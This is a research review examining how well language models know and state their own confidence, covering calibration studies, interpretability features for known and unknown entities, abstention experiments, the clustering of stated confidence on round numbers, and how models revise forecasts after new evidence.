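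Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of these models were trained only to predict text. On a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

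For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true or false and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also improved its judgement of short answers.

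Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. This ability transferred badly to a story-completion task, where the AUROC fell to 0.61 and the Brier score was 0.43 (on the 0 to 1 scale), much worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.85 and lowered the Brier score to 0.11.

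Such predictions might reflect how hard a question is for anyone rather than what this particular model knows. The researchers tested this by comparing two similarly capable models with different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's.

Developers now train chat models heavily on human preferences, which distorts their token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed one such model's calibration. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed temperatures of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, although on different questions. Damani and colleagues found that reasoning in writing distorts token probabilities further.

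### Features that mark known and unknown names

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that indicate whether it has the facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

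One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

The researchers then strengthened a feature while the model answered, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both features in the version of the model without chat training, so chat training apparently taught the model to use an existing recognition mechanism for refusals.

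These interventions added a vector about twice as large as the activations. A vector that large can change behaviour through a feature that the model otherwise hardly relies on, so *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two features in Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name feature's direction, which sharply reduced refusals.

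Recognising a name is also different from knowing the fact that a user wants. A model may have read a great deal about a footballer without learning where he was born, and a strong signal of familiarity could encourage a wrong answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests this distinction in Polish models, using names that are famous, real but obscure, or invented. It also cites work that traced hallucinations to "known answer" features that were active when they should not have been. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) defines unknown names more strictly, by searching training text to check that they never appear in it.

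Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature more directly related to errors. Among questions that a Gemma chat model answered, the feature's activity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined things, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so its answer did not convey the information about its ignorance that its activations carried.

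### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran a four-phase experiment.

1. The model answers 1,000 questions and cannot abstain. The researchers record the token probability of its answer. In a separate request, they show it the answer and ask how likely it is to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
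2. The model sees the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers steer the model's activations towards high or low confidence and count how often it abstains.
4. They instruct the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second phase, it abstained on 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose to only 69.1%. Its token probability from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, with a standardised effect about ten times as large. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

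Steering requires access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B for the third phase. They took 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding the resulting vector at full strength lowered abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The vector was at most 6% of the size of the activations, so this result is much better evidence of a mechanism that the model normally uses than the very large interventions in the work on names.

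It is less clear that the mechanism represents confidence in being right. The two groups of questions also differed in how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of steering's effect passed through a shift in confidence, but they count a lower probability of the abstention option as part of that shift. Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most probable, so their measure of confidence partly measures abstention itself.

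Higher thresholds led to more abstention in the fourth phase, but GPT-4o did not apply them literally. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

Verbalized confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the other. The two were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). Whatever verbalized confidence measures, it is related to abstention in a way that token probability does not fully capture.

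### An uneven comparison

Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for verbalized confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability. But they adjusted only the token probabilities, using 1,000 questions with known answers. Their supplementary results include the missing comparisons. In the table, "adjusted" means fitted to those questions.

| Model | ECE, written | ECE, written, adjusted | ECE, token | ECE, token, adjusted | AUROC, written | AUROC, token |
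|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The written rating was better calibrated than token probability in three of the four models before adjustment and in all four after it. The reported calibration advantage therefore comes from the labelled data, not from looking inside the model.

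The low ECE of the adjusted ratings is not impressive either. The researchers used a flexible method that can assign a separate accuracy to each step of the scale, whereas temperature scaling adjusts only one number. A rating that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is also easy to calibrate, like the constant 70% in the earlier example. The advantage of token probability is in discrimination, where its AUROC is 0.10 to 0.20 higher.

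Probes have the same advantage, since they learn from labelled answers. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on a model built for forecasting and got an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote. The written probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high above it. Events forecast at 93% happened 70% of the time, and those forecast at 75% happened only 44% of the time. Adjusting the written probabilities to match past outcomes would correct much of this overconfidence without access to the model's activations.

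Activations do not always contain a much better signal of a model's errors. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3's activations just before the model answered, and it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the token probability. The probe was linear and read only one position, so it could have missed information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

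### Confidence and commitment

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examines whether verbalized confidence estimates correctness at all. A model answers a question and, in a separate request, rates its confidence. A later request shows it the question and its answer again, without the rating, and has it choose between giving the answer to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". "Commitment" here means choosing to give the answer. The model has no information about this later choice when it rates its confidence.

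For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting whether the model would abstain and another for predicting whether its answer was correct. In four models that answered without reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions, the AUROC for abstention was higher by a median of 0.13 when the model chose a verbal category and 0.20 when it wrote a number from 0 to 100. For adjusted token probability, the median difference was only 0.02. Across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the average difference for verbalized confidence was 0.16. The difference was similar in four reasoning models and in tests with a prompt that dropped the advice to be careful, although removing that advice cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

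The rating may still be an estimate of correctness even though it predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness. A model could roughly estimate the probability that its answer is correct, report that estimate as its rating, and abstain whenever it is below 60%. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

Kumaran therefore used regression to remove the part of each verbal rating that token probability could predict, and tested what remained. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that the verbal rating could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

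Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Kumaran recorded them immediately after the model's answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes relied on directions in the activations that were almost exactly at right angles, so moving along one meant almost no movement along the other. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the verbalized-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probability. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, which is evidence of a causal link.

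However, the regression test depends on the questionable assumption that noise affects only the rating. Kumaran argues that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. But in the imaginary model above, the same rough estimate determines both the rating and the decision, so its errors would predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief about being right. For instance, if an answer looks plausible on a second reading, that could raise both the rating and the chance of commitment.

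If you already have a well-adjusted token probability from a model that doesn't reason in writing, its verbalized confidence tells you almost nothing more about whether the answer is correct. But for reasoning models, verbalized confidence was better than token probability at separating right from wrong answers in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make.

### A bad report or a different quantity

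*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls verbalized confidence a "readout failure", meaning that the model has the information but fails to put it into words. It cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where verbalized confidence was near chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also finds that probes detect faulty reasoning that verbalized confidence misses, but explains verbalized confidence differently. In the models it studies, verbalized confidence works like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible and does not grade the reasoning behind it.

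The geometry of activations does not settle which account is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict its accuracy and its written confidence. The probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in written confidence, and their directions were again at right angles to each other. Information about accuracy was therefore available, as the readout account requires, but the written number came from something else, as expected if it measures plausibility or commitment.

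The two explanations lead to different expectations about training. If the model has the information but reports it badly, modest training should teach it to state what a probe can already read. Its stated confidence should then separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probe does, including on new subjects where the probe still works. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tries this by training reasoning models to state the score of a calibrated probe. The fix may not be simple. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained a small Gemma model with agreement among samples as the target, and reports a negative result for its planned experiment and success only in a later attempt.

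If the rating measures commitment or plausibility, training could easily lower its ECE without raising its AUROC. The training run Wang and colleagues tracked followed this pattern, though that alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Kumaran suggests that training may have to change the internal state that both the rating and the decision to abstain depend on. Researchers could check for this by repeating the commitment experiment after training, on subjects the training left out. If the rating had become a better estimate of correctness, it would predict errors better than before, even among answers with the same token probability.

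## Do models use the whole probability scale?

When language models state their confidence as a number, they usually use only a few of the available values. Asked for an integer from 0 to 100, most write 90, 95 or 100 far more often than anything else. A user then can't tell which of a model's many "95%" answers are more likely to be correct. How much this clustering reduces accuracy depends on whether the model has any finer information to report.

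### A few favourite numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions). They asked each model for an answer and then for its confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

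| Model | Favourite value (share of ratings) | Right when it gave that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 78% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 92% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 90% | 15 |

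Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five, compared with about three quarters of the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. Every model was overconfident at the value it used most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave two thirds of its answers a rating of 100% and got 79% of those right.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. On TruthfulQA, Gemini gave 70% of its answers a confidence rating of 100. It was right on 75% of those answers and on 70% of all its answers. Even if its lower ratings had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.64. The limit is no higher on the other two datasets, yet the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79.

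*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) also found that models' confidence ratings cluster on a few values. When Qwen3-32B labeled 872 film reviews as positive or negative, it used eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. The same pattern appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three other classification tasks, and when the models reasoned before answering.

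### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the scale in the prompt by varying the number of steps, raising the lower end while keeping 100 at the top, and using unusual ranges such as 14 to 86. They converted every rating to its position between the two ends, so 15 on a 0 to 20 scale counts as 75%. Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, is meant to show how much of the available information about a model's errors its confidence conveys. The ideal value is 1.

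| Scale | Efficiency, average of seven models | Efficiency, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

All seven models (the six above and a small Llama 3) did best on the 0 to 20 scale. Its 21 steps match the multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale, which are almost exactly the values the models were already using. Any benefit must therefore come from how the models spread their ratings over those values.

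Most of the improvement in calibration comes from how the answers are binned. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the standard scale to 0.054 on the 0 to 20 scale. When Dai and Wang used bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The same change in binning shrank Llama 4 Maverick's improvement from 0.033 to 0.003.

Raising the lower end of the scale made the results worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models still gave ratings near the top. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3% of the range.

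Other work gives less reason to think the choice of scale matters much. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their experiment with a scale of 0 to 9, and their main score hardly changed (0.716 against 0.713 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.773 against 0.771 for Claude), although they did not try 0 to 20. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked two models to rate each word of their translations with either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The labels had a much lower ECE (0.12 against 0.26 for one model and 0.09 against 0.24 for the other), but they were worse at finding one model's errors and only slightly better at finding the other's. Words also need converting back into probabilities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what number "possible" stands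 for, and the average was about 51%, while people put it at about 37%.

### What meta-d' measures

The efficiency figures come from a method that psychologists designed for two-way choices. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, for example, people judged whether a target was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise and then rated their confidence. A score called d' ("d-prime") measures how well they judged the tilt. To calculate it, researchers take the shares of clockwise and of anticlockwise targets that a person called clockwise, convert each share to standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtract the second from the first. Shares of 84% and 16% become about +1 and −1, so d' is about 2. Someone who guesses has a d' of 0.

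Meta-d' is the d' that an observer who used the evidence perfectly would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. Efficiency is meta-d' divided by d'. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the choice is lost by the time the person rates their confidence. Dividing by d' adjusts for skill at the task, because people who are better at a task also have more evidence about their errors. For example, someone who is only guessing can't tell lucky answers from unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge.

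Dai and Wang's study doesn't use a two-way choice of this kind, and it computes both d' and meta-d' from the confidence ratings. For d', they take the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated above a cut-off, convert both, and subtract. Their formula for meta-d' is the same calculation with the cut-off at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. Fleming and Lau call this quantity "type 2 d'" and consider it problematic because it can change when a person only becomes more or less confident overall.

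Cacioli (2026) used a similar ratio in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and then withdrew those results. If meta-d' and d' both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and departures from 1 reflect the shape of the confidence distributions. Dai and Wang's ratios go as low as 0.62 on the standard scale and 0.40 on the 3 to 38 scale, perhaps because their meta-d' and d' use different cut-offs. Dividing their reported meta-d' by the ratio gives a d' of 1.9 to 2.0 for all six models on the standard scale, although the models' accuracy ranged from 68 to 81%. In an unbiased two-way choice, those accuracies would give d' values of about 0.9 and 1.8.

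The fixed cut-offs also fall at different ratings on each scale. A rating of 95 is above the 0.9 cut-off on the 0 to 100 scale, but on the 60 to 100 scale it is only 0.875 of the way up and counts as low confidence. On the 0 to 10 scale, only a 10 counts as high. So GPT-5.2's 0.95 against 0.92 doesn't show that it used more of its information on the 0 to 20 scale. Comparing AUROC across scales would have been a better test because AUROC needs no cut-off.

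Researchers can use meta-d' properly with a model if they give it two-way choices. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Efficiency was above 0.5 but below the ideal for every model on every task. The models' confidence ratings clustered even though the scale had only five points. Apart from the sentiment task, the models left part of the scale unused, and Mistral-Medium used essentially two points.

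### Where the round numbers come from

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often different numbers appear in training text. Their most direct evidence is the probability that two models gave to each number when writing their confidence. Among the top candidates, multiples of five received 92% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94% in Qwen3-235B. This shows that the preference is strong when the models write a number, but not where it came from.

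The preference for multiples of five persists even on scales meant to discourage it. On a scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, GPT-5.2 still chose one 58% of the time. It also gave 9% of its ratings well outside the range.

Counts of numbers in text loosely fit the idea that models favor certain percentages because those percentages are common in their training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100% in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and suggests that phrases such as "95% confidence interval" contribute. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) compared how often percentages appear in several kinds of text with how often commercial models use them as confidence values. The rank correlations were positive but weak to moderate, from 0.06 to 0.47, and nobody outside the companies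 knows whether the models were trained on those texts.

Models don't favour round numbers in every task, so frequency alone doesn't explain why they favour them when stating confidence. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models give to each integer when asked for a random one. Models trained only to predict text chose multiples of 10 about as often as they would if every integer were equally likely. The chat versions of the same models chose them at most 12% as often as that. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) likewise argues that models reproduce the way people pick random numbers, which simple counts don't capture. Models seem to have learned which numbers suit which purpose, and that round numbers suit statements of confidence.

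Ulmer and colleagues explain that people have good reasons to round. Saying "50%" signals an approximation and avoids the precision implied by "52%", which the speaker may not have. Models also round percentages unrelated to confidence. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, 89 to 100% of the portfolio shares that models recommended were multiples of five. With web search, the proportion fell to 63 to 69% in the GPT-5.4 family, so the tendency is not entirely fixed.

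A causal test would require changing the training text and measuring the effect, which none of this work does. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, come closest to identifying a mechanism. They changed a small model's choice of number from 17 to 15 by editing a single neuron's activity, but do not explain how training produced the original preference.

### Recovering finer values from the digits

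A model that writes "95" has also given some probability to other digits, and Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to get a finer number. They average over the possible digits in each position:

confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

Suppose a model gives 70% probability to 9 and 30% to 8 as the tens digit, then 80% to 5 and 20% to 0 as the units digit. The averages are 8.7 and 4, so its confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91%. The method treats the two digits as independent because a provider normally returns the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. The formula also can't handle 100, so it would need changing for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

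Qwen3-32B wrote 8 to 12 distinct confidence values on each task, and averaging increased this to between 630 and 2,227. The extra values help a user who wants to discard the least reliable answers. On the film reviews, discarding the 23.6% of answers with the lowest written confidence left the remaining answers 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to discard 39.7%, because that was the next available cut-off. With the averaged values, discarding 28.1% was enough.

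The researchers' main score is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a user discards more of the least confident ones. Averaging raised it from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed (0.235 to 0.234), so most of the benefit came from having more cut-offs to choose from, and calibration still needs a separate correction.

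Evaluators often draw the curve by joining the available cut-offs with straight lines. This can hide this benefit, because it scores a model as if it had cut-offs between the real ones. Of five methods, measuring confidence by agreement among four sampled answers ranked first when the researchers drew the curve with straight lines (0.808) and last when they drew it in steps (0.683).

Digit averaging takes no more compute than asking for a number, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Averaging the written confidence from four separate samples did about as well (0.734) but took four times the compute.

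### Are the finer numbers informative?

Using more distinct probabilities doesn't necessarily convey more information. For example, adding a random amount can turn "95%" into "94.3%". Researchers can check whether a model's finer distinctions are informative with the rounding test that Friedman and colleagues applied to human forecasters. They should first correct the calibration of the model's finest available values, using a separate set of questions. Otherwise, rounding could appear harmless just because it makes overconfident values less extreme. If rounding the corrected values doesn't make the score worse, the finer differences carried no detectable information.

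Reporting q when the true probability is p adds a loss of (p − q)² to the expected Brier score (0 to 1 version). If true probabilities are spread evenly over a bin of width w and the model always reports the midpoint, p − q ranges from −w/2 to w/2, and the average loss is w²/12.

| Rounding to | Bin width | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.50 | 0.0208 |
| Three levels | 0.33 | 0.0093 |
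| Tenths | 0.10 | 0.0008 |
| Twentieths | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Hundredths | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Meaningless digits worsen a model's expected Brier score by as much as meaningful digits improve it. If a model should say 95% but adds a random amount spread evenly over a range of width w, its expected score gets worse by the same w²/12.

Rounding a well-calibrated model's probabilities to the nearest tenth adds too little loss for a typical benchmark to detect. If true probabilities are spread evenly over the whole scale, it takes about 3,200 independent questions for the average added loss to reach twice its standard error. Miscalibration adds far more loss. The answers GPT-5.2 gave with 95% confidence were right 85% of the time, which adds an average of 0.01 per answer, twelve times as much as rounding.

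However, clustering can cause a larger loss than rounding alone would. Suppose a model writes "95" for every answer whose true chance of being right is between 60% and 100%. Its bin is 40 points wide, even though 95 looks like a value rounded to the nearest five. Correcting the label to 80% would fix the calibration but still leave a loss of 0.013. A rounding test on the written numbers can't detect this loss, because the information is missing from them. Researchers would have to compare the written numbers with a finer signal, such as the digit averages or a probe.

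### From quizzes to forecasts

Fine distinctions matter most near 0 and 100%, and the Brier score largely hides this. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model reports 5%. The error adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, the same as reporting 54% for a true 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the cost at the end of the scale is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.025 nats

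A nat is the unit of the logarithmic score when it uses natural logarithms. The error at 50% adds only about 0.003 nats to the expected penalty. Rounding a 1% probability down to zero is worse still, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens. For an insurer covering a £1 million loss, a 1% risk means an expected payout of £10,000, and a 5% risk means £50,000.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses a hypothetical set of questions to show how an average score can hide skill at predicting rare events. Half the questions are coin tosses, and the other half concern events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who always states these base rates has a Brier score of 0.149 (0 to 1 version). One who predicts every rare event perfectly, but does no better on the coin tosses, improves the score only to 0.125. The paper recommends reporting calibration and the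 logarithmic score alongside the Brier score.

In a quiz, a model rates the answer it thinks is right, so most ratings fall near the top of the scale. Forecasting questions often ask whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, so the useful distinctions are near the bottom. A model that writes only multiples of five has to call a 1% risk either 0% or 5%. Given the quiz results, forecasts probably cluster too, especially since models also round portfolio shares, but the quiz results can't show how much clustering would harm forecasts. Training on real outcomes may also change how a model uses the scale. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) measures this directly.

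Some evidence suggests that token probabilities help with forecasting real events. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used them to extract forecasts from GPT-4o about 240 days before checking the outcomes. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.186 (0 to 1 version), 19% better than a baseline using the same model. This gain is much larger than undoing rounding to tenths could produce, so finer numbers alone are unlikely to explain it.

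For most forecasts between about 10 and 90%, steps of five or ten percentage points are fine enough, and correcting miscalibration should come first. The forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied assigned a 75% probability to events that happened 44% of the time, an error that reduces accuracy over a hundred times as much as rounding to tenths. Finer values are worth having when a user needs a precise cut-off for discarding answers, or when a decision depends on whether a risk is 1% or 5%.

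## How do models revise a forecast when new evidence arrives?

As news about an open event comes in, a forecaster has to decide how far each piece should move the forecast. Bayes' rule gives the answer if you know how strong the evidence is, and a second test applies if you don't. Researchers have tested language models against these standards, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that models respond too little to evidence or become more fixed in their first opinion, while others found that models overreact. The studies differ in what evidence the models received, how the researchers asked for a probability, and whether the model could see its earlier forecast.

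### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A forecast of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. To revise it, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. If a poll result is twice as likely when the event will happen, the odds become 0.86, which is a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%. If the result is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 0.51 and the forecast should rise only to 34%.

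A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise the forecast from 46% to 63%, but only if it adds new information. If it is another article about the same poll, the forecast should stay at 46%.

Real news rarely comes with a known likelihood ratio, but researchers can still check whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. If you expect your forecast to be higher tomorrow, you already have a reason to raise it today. Your current forecast must therefore equal the average of your possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, which is called the martingale property. For example, a forecast of 40% that will move to either 60% or 20% with equal chance has this property, because the average of the two is 40%.

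The average change in a forecast should be zero, but a fall can still be much more likely than a rise. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening before a deadline, including a 5% chance of happening this week. If it happens this week, the forecast rises to 100%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 15.8%. The forecast has a 95% chance of falling, but its average is still 20%.

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move in total. Measure the uncertainty in a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If p′ is the next forecast and E means "the expected value of", then

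E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)].

The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, the forecast moves 20 points either way, so the squared movement is 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.24 (if the forecast rises to 60%) or 0.16 (if it falls to 20%). The average of the two is 0.20, so the expected fall is also 0.04. Movement beyond this amount, called excess movement, suggests that the forecaster is overreacting to news and then having to reverse. Atanasov and colleagues used the same rule as a benchmark for human forecasters, applying it until the outcome was known.

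Passing these tests doesn't make a forecaster good, because someone who ignores all news and repeats 40% every day has no predictable changes and no excess movement. A forecaster can also fail them while updating correctly if its first forecasts were miscalibrated. For example, if a model opens at 90% on events that happen 70% of the time and then learns from good evidence, its forecasts will fall on average. This drop looks like overreaction even though it corrects a mistake in the opening forecast.

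### Revisions compared with a crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models with users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news article. To find new developments, they looked for new comments under a question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article closest in meaning to it.

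Each model forecast the event twice, in separate prompts. The first prompt gave the question as of the day it opened. The second gave the question with the article's title and headline, as of the day the article appeared. The models answered on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"). The six models were three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series and their three ordinary counterparts. All had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

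Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often revise in the right direction but not far enough, though their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. They classified each revision as up, down or unchanged, and the models' label matched the crowd's in 22 to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match in 33%. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, without requesting probabilities. The two larger reasoning models then matched the crowd in 47% and 49% of cases. Models may be able to identify the right direction but lose that information when they produce probabilities.

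The evidence that the moves were too small is also indirect. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the EvolveCast paper does not directly compare the size of the models' moves with the crowd's. It reports the squared difference between them, which would be large whether the models moved too little or too much. The set-up also makes small moves likely:

- A scale from 1 to 10 cannot register small steps. If the right revision is from 30% to 34%, a model that answered 3 must either stay at 3 or overshoot to 4.
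- The crowd's revision reflects everything that happened since the question opened, while the model saw only a headline.
- The standard is the crowd's opinion and not the truth, and the crowd may have reacted to different news from the article that the search found.

The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 80% to 90% then becomes a rise of less than 4 points, which makes the sizes of the revisions even harder to compare.

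Giving the models more information did not help. When the prompt included every article since the question opened, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less often (32% instead of 35%, and 30% instead of 34%). They more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not. Telling the models the crowd's current forecast did not measurably improve results.

Jhang tested models on simpler evidence with a known direction. Each item had a description of a scene, a statement about it, and a sentence that a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. Models gave the probability of the statement with and without the extra sentence, in separate requests. All 15 configurations (models with particular settings) changed their probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The average change for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol was 25 points. Nobody knows whether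 that is the right amount, because the people who wrote the sentences recorded only whether each one made the statement more or less likely.

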